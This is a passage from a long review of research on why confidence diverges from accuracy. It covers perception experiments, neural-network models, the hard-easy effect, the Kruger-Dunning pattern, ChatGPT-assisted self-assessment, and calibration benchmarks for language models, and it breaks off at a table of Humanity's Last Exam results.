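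In the last row, noise increases without the signal getting stronger. Accuracy falls and confidence rises, as they did when researchers stimulated visual areas of the brain in people and monkeys. Miyoshi and colleagues attribute the result in people to this added noise, and suggest that the same thing happens when people's attention is elsewhere. On this view, the stimulation disturbs vision but doesn't directly affect how the brain computes confidence.

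Extra noise can also lower confidence. If the evidence averaged ±3, well beyond the cutoff, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 would lower the share of high-confidence answers from 93% to 79%. This may be why the volatile motion that Zylberberg and colleagues used in 2016 raised confidence mainly when the motion was weak.

In early versions of the account, people use the same cutoff whatever the noise. Later experiments, including one by Denison and colleagues in 2018, showed that people partly adjust their cutoffs, but this still leaves a gap in confidence. Suppose a person's cutoffs should be 1.5 for ordinary displays and 3 for variable ones, but they drift towards each other, to 2 and 2.5. The person will then report high confidence on 7% of the ordinary displays and 27% of the variable ones. Rahnev found this kind of drift in the 2021 experiment in which people alternated between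 two tasks, one with much noisier displays.

In a related proposal, Herce Castañón and colleagues suggested in 2019 that people overlook the noise in their own thinking. They asked people to judge the average tilt of several gratings. When the gratings had more contrast but more varied tilts, people were too confident and made too little use of a hint about which answer was more likely. But more widely spread evidence could explain both results. If the distributions of evidence for the two answers are wider and further apart, moving the decision boundary by the same amount changes fewer answers, so people appear to ignore the hint.

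### The same effect in image-recognition networks

Positive evidence and variance neglect are hard to tell apart as explanations because researchers can't directly observe the evidence a person uses, and models of both kinds can fit the same ratings. In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) therefore studied image-recognition networks, whose internal activity they could measure.

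They trained 25 copies of each of three networks, a small one with four layers and two much deeper ones, to judge the tilt of striped patterns called gratings. One task used arrays of eight gratings, another used overlaid gratings like those of Koizumi and colleagues, and the third used a single grating in noise. Each task had three levels of display strength, which the researchers set so that the networks got about 70% right at every level. A network's final output was a number between 0 and 1. Whether it was above or below 0.5 determined the answer, and its distance from 0.5 determined the confidence. Because both came from the same number, the networks could not use the contrary evidence for their answers but ignore it for their confidence.

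Even so, confidence rose with display strength for every network on every task. In the final layer, stronger displays moved the evidence for the two tilts further apart and made it more variable, as in the example of drifting dots. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, higher contrast mainly increased the distance, and more variable displays mainly increased the spread. On two of the three tasks, each network also reproduced the crossover in meta-d′ that Maniscalco, Peters and Lau had predicted from positive evidence.

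The positive evidence rule is therefore not necessary for either of the effects that researchers most often cite in its favour. The networks show how neglect of variance could arise without a special rule for confidence, though they do not prove that people neglect it. They used the same formula to convert evidence into confidence for every picture. Their earlier layers would have had to scale down the evidence from noisier displays to keep confidence equal across displays, and they had not learned to do so in training.

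Training a network to estimate its own chance of being right does not necessarily remove the effect. Miyoshi and colleagues report that a network trained this way by Webb and colleagues in 2023 still showed human-like dissociations between accuracy and confidence, which depended on features of the training pictures such as varying contrast. A Bayesian model based on the statistics of those pictures predicted the network's responses better than a positive evidence model did. A system may therefore learn how strength and reliability are related in the pictures it usually encounters, then misjudge displays in which an experimenter has changed that relationship.

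The networks differed from people on the coloured shapes used by Boldt and colleagues. When the colours varied more, people were less confident but the networks were more confident. One possible reason is that people give less weight to very unusual colours, which would reduce the evidence they get from a varied display.

Rahnev considers variance neglect the most promising explanation for most known dissociations, but it does not easily explain the experiment in which people chose the group with either more or fewer dots. If extra dots only made the evidence noisier, they should have raised confidence in both tasks, whereas they lowered it when people were looking for the smaller group. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* proposes that the relevant evidence depends on the goal, so when people are looking for the smaller group, each additional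 dot in a group is evidence against choosing it. This is compatible with the positive evidence explanation, as long as "evidence for the chosen option" does not simply mean the strength of the picture.

### Font size, speed and beliefs about ability

Cues other than the evidence can also affect confidence. Psychologists have paid particular attention to fluency, the feeling that something is easy to process. In a 2008 study by Rhodes and Castel, people were more confident that they would remember words in large type, although font size made almost no difference to how many they recalled. Gill and colleagues found in 1998 that participants with a richer impression of someone were more confident in predicting that person's answers to a questionnaire, but no more accurate.

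Two studies have found that confidence in a perceptual judgement depends partly on the physical effort of indicating the answer. Response time is a more natural cue, since quick answers are generally more accurate than slow ones. Kiani and colleagues argued in 2014 that taking longer over a decision lowers people's confidence in it. If this explained most dissociations between accuracy and confidence, people would respond faster in whichever condition made them more confident. They did in some experiments, including those with single gratings and volatile motion. But Rahnev cites others in which response times followed accuracy instead, and one study that found both patterns.

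People's beliefs about their own ability can change their confidence without changing their answers. For evidence one standard deviation from the boundary, the right confidence is 73% with a d′ of 1 and 88% with a d′ of 2, so a person whose d′ is 1 but who believes it is 2 will say 88%. They will still choose the same answers, because the belief does not move the boundary. This would explain why false feedback changed people's confidence but not their accuracy in an experiment by Van Marcke and colleagues.

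It is rational for people to use a cue if, in their experience, it has accompanied correct answers and it adds information to the evidence itself. People who are told they did worse than others have good reason to expect more mistakes, and they cannot know that the researcher assigned the feedback at random. Confidence leak may also be reasonable. Outside the laboratory, one hard judgement often follows another, for instance in bad light, so it can make sense to carry some doubt from one to the next. As Rahnev points out, a dissociation between confidence and accuracy would be a mistake for someone with full information about the situation, but people rarely have it.

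This defence fails when people know a cue is irrelevant, as the motion was when Spence and colleagues asked about brightness. People learned which feature to judge only after seeing the displays, so they had to watch both and may then have been unable to ignore one. The drift between cutoffs in alternating tasks also seems to be a limitation rather than a strategy, because people struggle to maintain two sets of standards.

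In the weighted evidence and visibility model, confidence combines the evidence for the answer with an extra cue, an impression of how clear the display is. In Shekhar and Rahnev's comparison, the model ranked fourth on the gratings and second on the moving dots. It was the only one of the original 14 models flexible enough to capture all the patterns the researchers examined. However, nobody has yet used it to explain a dissociation. Rahnev argues that extra cues probably have only a small influence in most perception experiments because the displays are so plain. They may matter more in everyday judgements.

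### One signal or two

In a first-order account, confidence comes from the same signal as the answer. The drifting-dots example fits this account because the sign of the evidence determines the person's answer and the evidence's distance from zero determines their confidence. In a second-order account, confidence comes from a partly separate process that evaluates the answer. This process may have its own noisy copy of the evidence or use information that arrives after the decision.

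The two accounts differ most clearly over mistakes. With a single signal, a person can be unsure of an answer but cannot think it is probably wrong, because evidence favouring the other answer would have led them to choose that one. A second signal allows them to think their answer is probably wrong, as happens when someone realises they have pressed the wrong key.

In *Confidence controls perceptual evidence accumulation*, Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian (2020) found support for the idea that people evaluate their confidence partly separately from making the decision itself. People saw a series of images and decided which of two categories the images came from. When they could not control how many images they saw, they behaved as if they had stopped using new ones for their decision once they had enough evidence. Their confidence had no such limit, so it could reflect evidence that their decision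 had not used.

Brain recordings and interventions also separate accuracy from confidence. In the study by Peters and colleagues, the program could predict answers from about 250 milliseconds after the picture appeared, but confidence only from about 450 milliseconds. Activity at the back of the brain was important for predicting answers, while the signals for confidence were more widely distributed. Miyoshi and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Cortese and colleagues in which people in a scanner received feedback on their brain activity. When activity in frontal and parietal areas shifted towards patterns associated with high or low confidence, people's confidence rose or fell but their accuracy did not change. In rats choosing between smells, switching off part of the frontal cortex made confidence a less reliable guide to whether a choice was correct, but did not make the choices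 less accurate.

These results show that confidence depends on brain areas that aren't needed to produce the answer. They don't rule out a first-order account, because those areas could receive the decision signal at a later stage and distort it.

Shekhar and Rahnev's comparison of models does not settle the question either. One second-order model ranked third of 12 on the letter task but 13th and 12th of 14 on the other tasks. Another, with two correlated signals, did well on letters and gratings, but in tests on simulated data the researchers could not reliably tell it apart from its competitors. The best model for letters and gratings used a single signal and added random noise to the confidence cutoffs, with more noise in cutoffs further from the boundary.

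### Why random noise seldom creates a gap

Random noise in confidence ratings, called metacognitive noise, can explain why a person's M-ratio is below 1, but it usually cannot explain why people are more confident in one condition than in another.

Suppose a person's ratings average 70 for correct answers and 60 for wrong ones, and both sets form bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. The AUROC is 0.76. If a random error that averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 10 is added to every rating, the averages remain 70 and 60, but the two sets overlap more and the AUROC drops to 0.69. Adding this noise to only one of two conditions with the same accuracy and average confidence would therefore leave their averages equal over many trials.

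Variance neglect has the opposite effect. The person judging the drifting dots loses no information between answer and rating, so their M-ratio is 1 for both ordinary and variable displays. But they report high confidence on 18% of the ordinary displays and 51% of the variable ones. An M-ratio of 1 in both conditions therefore does not guarantee that confidence is comparable between them.

Random errors in confidence ratings do not always cancel out. Someone who would otherwise say 100% can only err downwards, so noise lowers average confidence when most ratings are near the top of the scale. The amount of noise may also differ between conditions. Boldt and colleagues concluded in 2025 that giving less weight to unusual colours might not fully explain why varied colours lower people's confidence, and they had to use a different amount of metacognitive noise for each condition in their model.

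## Confidence that does not keep up with difficulty or expertise

When questions get harder, people and language models get fewer of them right, and their confidence usually falls too, but not by enough. As a result, they are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. This differs from the experiments described so far, which mostly held accuracy steady and found that confidence changed.

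### Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's question

In *Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?* (1977), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked participants to choose between two answers and give a probability, from 50% to 100%, that their choice was right. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips describe the experiments in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976).

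Two of the tasks were close to impossible. In one, participants judged whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a picture. In the other, they used a stock's price chart to predict whether it would be up or down three weeks later. They answered correctly for 53% of the drawings and 47% of the stocks, and their confidence had no visible relation to their accuracy.

In another experiment, a little knowledge improved both accuracy and calibration. People studied ten handwriting samples and then judged whether a European or an American had written each of ten new ones. Those who had studied correctly labeled samples got 71% right and were much better calibrated than those who had studied unlabeled samples, who got 51%.

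But calibration did not keep improving with knowledge. On general-knowledge questions, the people who knew least were very overconfident about the hardest questions, while the people who knew most were clearly underconfident about the easiest. Across 16 experiments, average confidence rose closely with accuracy (the correlation was 0.91), so people did notice when a test was hard. But accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. A line joining the ends of those ranges rises by only about 0.4 points of confidence for each point of accuracy. On that line, confidence equals accuracy at a little over 80%, which is about where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought people were best calibrated.

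The researchers checked whether the pattern came from mixing hard and easy questions in one test. They gave one new group of participants 50 hard questions and another group 50 easy ones, and the pattern was the same. Unlucky guesses in the new groups also could not have made a question count as hard, because the researchers had classified the questions by how earlier participants did.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether experts have a better sense of where their knowledge ends by giving graduate students in psychology 50 questions about psychology and 50 about other subjects. The students got 76% right on both sets and were equally well calibrated on both. At the same accuracy, knowing a field well gave them no extra insight into which answers to trust.

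### Why the hard-easy effect appears

The most direct explanation is that confidence responds too weakly to difficulty. People may start from a habitual level, perhaps 75%, and adjust it too little. This describes the effect more than it explains it, but it predicts that the effect should appear even when a question's difficulty is obvious.

Another explanation is regression to the mean, which can produce the effect even in someone who is perfectly calibrated. Suppose Nina takes a test in which half the questions are easy for her and half are hard. She has a 90% chance of getting an easy question right and a 60% chance of getting a hard one right. She correctly judges whether a question is easy or hard 80% of the time. Of the questions that feel easy, 80% are easy and 20% are hard, so she answers 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of them correctly. By the same reasoning, she answers 66% of the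 questions that feel hard correctly. Nina knows these two rates and states them as her confidence.

| Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feel easy to Nina | 84% | 84% |
| Feel hard to Nina | 66% | 66% |
| Are easy | 90% | 80% |
| Are hard | 60% | 70% |

If a researcher sorts Nina's answers by her confidence, she shows no calibration error, but if the researcher sorts them by actual difficulty, she is 10 points underconfident on easy questions and 10 points overconfident on hard ones. Nina can't adjust her confidence for differences in difficulty that she doesn't perceive, so this pattern isn't a mistake on her part.

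Nina allows for her uncertainty about the questions, but random error in the ratings themselves has a different effect. It mostly cancels out within each level of difficulty, for the reason given in the previous section. But when researchers group answers by rating, some of those rated 95% will have that rating only because an error pushed it up, so people look overconfident at the top of the scale. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed in 1994 that the same ratings can look overconfident or underconfident depending on how researchers group them.

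Regression to the mean can explain why the gap between confidence and accuracy changes with difficulty, but not why people would be overconfident on average. Nina's average confidence is 75%, the same as her average accuracy.

In 1991, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues offered a third explanation, which attributes the overconfidence to the choice of questions. A person asked to say which of two cities is larger may pick the one they have heard more about. If that rule works for 80% of all pairs of cities, 80% is the right confidence for a pair drawn at random. But quiz writers like surprising answers. If half the pairs in a quiz are exceptions to the rule, accuracy drops to 50% and the person looks 30 points overconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues had warned about such "deceptive" items, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia.

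Gigerenzer's participants were overconfident by about 14 points on ordinary general-knowledge questions but by only about 1 point on randomly drawn pairs of German cities. Peter Juslin reported a similar contrast in 1994 between randomly selected questions and ones that people had picked for a test. But Gigerenzer's random questions were also easier (72% correct against 53%), so the hard-easy effect alone predicts less overconfidence on them. Random selection also does not always remove overconfidence. When Griffin and Tversky (1992) drew pairs of American states at random and asked which had the higher rate of high-school graduation, people were about 66% sure and about 50% right.

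Some evidence from forecasting favours Gigerenzer. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked 150 Israeli students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Nobody knew the answers yet, so the researchers could not pick questions because their answers were surprising. The students were untrained and not experts in foreign affairs, yet their calibration was remarkably good apart from a few points. Lichtenstein and colleagues had no explanation for this. The study covered only 15 events, which is few for a general conclusion about how people forecast.

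The choice of questions can make any person or AI system that doesn't know everything look overconfident. Suppose a researcher builds a test from all the false statements that a person believes with more than 50% confidence. The person will get every question wrong, however sensible their beliefs are, and look very overconfident. A test made only of their true beliefs would make them look underconfident. Builders of AI tests also select for mistakes, though less strictly, when they discard questions that current models already answer correctly. A finding of overconfidence therefore depends on the set of questions, and it is weak evidence about someone's judgement if their own mistakes determined which questions were included.

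### Eleven language models and the length of a life

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested for the hard-easy effect in 11 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Five were reasoning models and six were ordinary chat models. All date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released much more capable models, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

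On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. How large this gap is depends on the mix of questions. Here are the averages over the 11 models for each of the six sets:

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Science trivia | 96% | 91% |
| Reading passages from the SAT, a US college admission test | 94% | 82% |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| Logic puzzles from the LSAT, a US law-school admission test | 59% | 84% |
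| Predicting lifespans | 53% | 61% |
| Judging answers supplied by the researchers | 52% | 69% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. The 52% in the last row is the share of supplied answers that were true, so it doesn't measure difficulty. With each set weighted equally, average confidence is 80% and average accuracy is 73%.

The averages for the logic puzzles combine two different groups of models. Four models got between 95% and 97% of the puzzles right, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven got 37% right on average, with an average confidence of 78%. Accuracy on the same 86 puzzles differed by 59 points between the groups, but confidence differed by only 16. GPT-4o, one of those seven, was right 36% of the time and 86% confident.

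Puzzles, trivia and reading passages differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, a test that varies little else. The prompt gives an American's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses how old the person will be when they die, and gives the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers can calculate the actual probability from US Social Security Administration death rates, so they compare the model's confidence with that instead of with a single outcome that may be lucky. The best possible guesses would have fallen within the given range 56.8% of the time on average.

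| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Score (average true probability) | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The two kinds of model guessed almost equally well, but the chat models' calibration error was four times as large. The last row shows the slope of a line relating overconfidence to difficulty. Since all the models guessed nearly as well as possible, a model that always gave the same confidence would have a slope of about 1, and one whose confidence fell as fast as its chance of being right would have a slope of about 0. Claude Haiku 3, a small Anthropic model, had a slope of 0.996. Its confidence averaged 80% and hardly depended on whether its guess had to be within one year or twenty.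 DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a slope of 0.05.

Across all 11 models, confidence averaged 34.2% when the guess had to be within one year, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%.

LifeEval separates the rival explanations better than a quiz can. It has no trick questions, because every combination of age, sex and margin has a known answer, and luck cannot affect which questions count as hard. Nina's excuse is also weak here, because the prompt states the margin, and a margin of one year is plainly harder than one of twenty. Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, but errors in both directions should largely cancel over hundreds of questions. The explanation that best fits the results, at least for the chat models, is that confidence responds too weakly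 to difficulty.

Part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from recalling the death-rate tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check whether answers relied on specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from OpenAI's o3. But it found almost none in the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, whose ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063 were lower than that of any chat model, so recall can't explain the whole advantage.

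The reasoning models' advantage was much smaller elsewhere. On the true-or-false trivia, their average ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the chat models. When the researchers supplied answers and asked how likely they were to be right, Claude Sonnet 4's average estimate was 96%, although almost half of the answers were false. Being able to adjust confidence to a margin of error stated in the prompt does not seem to help a model notice a false answer.

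### Doctors, weather forecasters and feedback

Physicians' confidence responded especially weakly to difficulty in a 2013 study by Meyer and colleagues, who asked 118 American general internists to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. The internists got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a ten-point scale. They were also less likely to ask for further tests when they were more confident. *Bold and Wrong*, an article from a patient-safety organisation, reports that the doctors generally did not seek more tests or consultations for the difficult cases. Two hard cases are a small sample, and both may have been misleading, as quiz questions can be. But real patients can have misleading symptoms too, and a confident doctor has less reason to recheck a diagnosis.

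More information can increase people's confidence in a judgement without making it more accurate. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 study in which Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, including eight clinical psychologists, a young man's case history in four instalments. They answered the same questions about him after each instalment. Their accuracy stayed below 30%, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

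*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compared experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers. But they were at least as confident as the nonexperts in their wrong answers, and their resolution was similarly low. A layperson therefore can't take an expert's certainty as a sign that the expert is right in that particular case.

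Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions that he had graded by how sure he was. The predictions he called "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for "normal probability" and 78.7% for "doubtful". Cooke could clearly tell his safer predictions from his riskier ones, but we can't check exactly how well calibrated he was, because a word like "doubtful" doesn't specify a frequency.

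American forecasters later gave numerical probabilities, which were not especially accurate at first. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City overstated the chance of rain or snow across most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that this was because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. By 1967–68, the US Weather Bureau's forecasts for the nearest period differed from the observed frequencies by only 3 percentage points on average, over more than 16,800 forecasts. For the most distant of three periods, the difference was 5 points. Allan Murphy, who devised the split of the Brier score described earlier, attributed this close match to the forecasters' years of practice with probabilities. He also noted that these forecasts came from their ordinary work, while some of the earlier ones came from experiments or concerned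 events to which forecasters did not usually assign probabilities.

Forecasters make the same kind of judgement thousands of times and see the outcome the next day, while many doctors never learn whether a particular diagnosis was right. Feedback is therefore a plausible cause of the difference in calibration, but forecasters and doctors also differ in other ways, so experiments on training are better evidence.

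In a 1958 experiment by Adams and Adams, people judged whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. Fourteen of them saw their own calibration results after each of five sessions, and their average error fell by 48%. A comparison group of six saw only how often they had used each rating, and their average error rose by 36%. Oskamp (1962) compared two kinds of training with undergraduates who judged from personality-test profiles whether hospital patients had psychiatric or purely medical problems.

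| Training | Accuracy before and after | Confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for judging the profiles | 67%, 73% | 78%, 78% |
| Feedback on calibration | 68%, 68% | 78%, 74% |

Both kinds of training reduced overconfidence. The rules improved the students' answers but did not change their confidence, while the feedback made them less confident without changing their answers.

Feedback on overall results may not remove the hard-easy effect. In a 1960 study by Clarke, five listeners did twelve practice tests in which they checked their own calibration, then identified words through noise. They were well calibrated on average across the words, but tended to be overconfident about words that were hard to make out and underconfident about clear ones.

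Useful feedback also requires many judgements. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated someone who says 20% when the right figure is 35%, and 80% when it is 70%. On a test of 100 questions, this person had up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated. A forecaster soon makes more than 100 forecasts, but a doctor may never see 100 confirmed outcomes for one type of difficult case.

### Why top performers underrate themselves

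People's assessments of their own skill vary less than their actual skill, much as their confidence varies less than the difficulty of the questions. In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic, and asked them to rank themselves against the other students. In one test of logical reasoning, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Those in the top quarter scored at the 86th and placed themselves at the 68th.

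Kruger and Dunning explained the two errors differently. Poor performers lack the skills needed to recognise a wrong answer. Top performers judge their own work fairly well but assume that others find the task as easy as they do. As evidence, they found that top students raised their estimates of their own rank after seeing other students' answers, while the bottom students did not.

Critics reply that much of this pattern would appear even if self-knowledge had nothing to do with skill. Suppose all the students are equally able, luck alone decides their scores, and everyone guesses the 65th percentile because most people think they are a bit better than average. The bottom quarter would average about the 12th percentile and seem to overrate themselves by more than 50 points, while the top quarter would average about the 88th and seem to underrate themselves by more than 20. These hypothetical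 figures are close to the real ones.

Luck is not the whole story, though. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, used a model that separates it from skill. They applied it to data from an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues, in which 3,543 people answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT. Each person has an underlying skill θ, and their score is a lucky or unlucky draw around it:

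expected share correct = Φ(θ)

expected share they think is correct = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

Φ turns a position on the bell curve into a share. The bias b raises everybody's estimate. Fernandes and colleagues call σ noise, but in the formula it reduces the effect of skill on the estimate. If σ is 1, self-estimates respond to skill as strongly as scores do. For the 3,543 people, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78. With these values, someone whose skill earns 31% will on average expect 44%, and someone whose skill earns 84% will expect 76%.

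So even after allowing for luck in the scores, the best performers tended to underrate themselves and the worst to overrate themselves. This doesn't establish Kruger and Dunning's explanation. People who have only a rough idea of their own skill should guess closer to the average, as Nina did with questions whose difficulty she couldn't judge, and this alone would raise σ above 1.

### Solving law-school problems with ChatGPT

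Fernandes and colleagues also tested whether people can judge their own performance when an AI system helps them. In their first study, 246 people answered the same 20 logic questions with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open beside them, and had to send it at least one message per question. People in the earlier study, who had no help, got 9.5 right on average. Those using ChatGPT got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5.

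People also overestimate their scores on this test without ChatGPT, so this result does not show that ChatGPT made the participants overconfident. The second study had its own group that worked without ChatGPT, and participants could earn a bonus for accurate estimates.

| Second study | With ChatGPT | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 245 | 207 |
| Average score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
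| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Average AUROC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People with ChatGPT scored 3.6 points higher than people without it and expected to score 3.5 points higher, so both groups overestimated their scores by about the same amount. Confidence in individual answers was no better or worse at separating right answers from wrong ones with ChatGPT than without it. In the first study, the bias in the model was about twice as large with ChatGPT as without it, but in the second study, where the comparison is fairer, the two groups did not clearly differ.

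The similar totals may come from different mistakes. Someone working alone misjudges their own reasoning, while someone who copies a question into ChatGPT also has to judge ChatGPT. Participants in the first study thought ChatGPT would have got nearly 18 of the 20 questions right by itself, but it averaged 13.65 in 100 test runs. That belief could account for most of their overestimate. Of these participants, 59% reported relying on ChatGPT heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

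Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the pattern described by Kruger and Dunning disappears when people use AI, because σ was close to 1 in both groups with ChatGPT. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, likewise describes low and high performers as overestimating their scores by similar amounts. However, the raw scores in the second study still show a weaker version of the pattern. Among people using ChatGPT, the bottom quarter overestimated their scores by more than the top quarter did, although the difference, in standard deviations, was about half as large as in the group without ChatGPT.

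The study's most widely reported result is that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", as Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The evidence is a weak correlation, about 0.2, between overestimation and people's own ratings of their technical understanding of AI. People who overrate their test scores may simply overrate their understanding of AI as well.

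Long-term effects are harder to judge. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small-to-moderate declines in people's awareness of their own thinking when they routinely hand work to AI and seldom evaluate themselves. Because the review set out to collect negative effects, it can't show how typical they are. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants underestimated their scores on a six-question final test. The group that had only an AI assistant underestimated by about half a question, and the group without AI by about one question. Differences between groups were not statistically significant in these estimates or in how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

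## How well accurate language models judge their own answers

The best language models of 2026 answer most factual questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, got 79% right on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of knowledge in fields from law to software engineering. Models differ much more in how well they judge their own answers. Some recent models state confidence close to their accuracy, while others that are just as accurate are far too confident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on one test and almost certainly very overconfident on another.

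### Fifteen models on 200 private questions

Confidence Bench, the July 2026 test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, compares the stated confidence of 15 models, the latest from early 2026. ffrench-Constant wrote the 200 questions without help from AI and keeps them private, so models can't have learned the answers in training. A quarter of the questions are calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option. The rest are the spatial puzzles, questions about the wording of books and unanswerable questions mentioned earlier. Each model took the whole test three times, choosing among four options and giving the probability that its choice was right.

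The table shows nine of the models and a human volunteer. The skill score, calculated from the published accuracy and Brier score, is 0 for anyone who does no better than stating their overall accuracy every time.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.50 |
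| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | −0.48 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same Brier score, so that score alone can't support the study's main claim that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. The claim may still be right, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy, and Gemini answered 7 percentage points more of the questions correctly. If each model had given its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and Claude 0.182. Compared with these baselines, Claude's actual confidence ratings improved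 its score by 44% and Gemini's by 28%. Claude's ECE is also slightly lower, but the difference is no larger than the variation between runs. A smoothed version of ECE that doesn't sort answers into groups shows a wider gap (0.059 for Claude and 0.115 for Gemini).

Models with equal accuracy can differ considerably in calibration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got 69% right, but Gemini's ECE was twice as large. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 at low effort both got about 75% right, but Claude had the larger ECE. Accuracy is still relevant, since the four least accurate of the 15 models are all among the five with the worst Brier scores.

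Only those five scored worse than the random guesser's 0.1875. That comparison is harsh, because a model that is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence to its answers would also score worse, at 0.24. A fairer baseline is the score each model would get if its confidence always equaled its overall accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro matches that baseline, and only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite do worse.

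More reasoning usually went with better scores. GPT-5 provides the cleanest test because the same model ran at three effort settings. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, though the low-effort score varied considerably between runs. Accuracy changed by less than two points, so most of that improvement came from better confidence ratings. High effort brought no further gain, with a score of 0.121.

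Larger models also tended to do better than smaller ones of the same generation. Among Anthropic's models, this remains true after allowing for accuracy. Its newer models improved too, with the skill score of the large Opus models rising from 0.13 to 0.22 to 0.44 over three versions. Among OpenAI's models, the advantage of size disappears after allowing for accuracy. The small GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano have skill scores of 0.35 and 0.36, about the same as the full model at standard effort. Refusals complicate that comparison, because GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time, mainly on questions about the wording of books, where models often cited copyright. The study treats a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated.

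The volunteer had the lowest ECE and the highest skill score in the table, but one person can't represent people in general. The volunteer also had internet access and a minute for each question, which must have helped with some of the books. Steyvers and Peters describe a broader comparison by Cash and colleagues (2025), in which people and models were both overconfident on the same tasks, and their confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers about equally well. That study did not correct for differences in accuracy.

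Models can also be underconfident, as Claude Opus 4.6 was on all four kinds of question. On the unanswerable questions, the volunteer was right 28% of the time, about the same as chance. The strongest models guessed much better than that, and may have used general knowledge, such as the usual colour of kiosks in Madrid, without counting it as evidence.

### Questions that earlier models got wrong

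The same Claude model gets very different results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions that Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a question qualified only if several leading models failed it or, if it was multiple choice, did no better than chance. Experts submitted more than 70,000 questions. About 13,000 passed this filter, and human reviewers chose from those.

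Models state their confidence with each answer. Scale AI then calculates a variant of ECE that squares the gap in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's figures from February 2026. The table below adds a last column to these figures, showing the error a model with the same accuracy would have if it always claimed 100% confidence.

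| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
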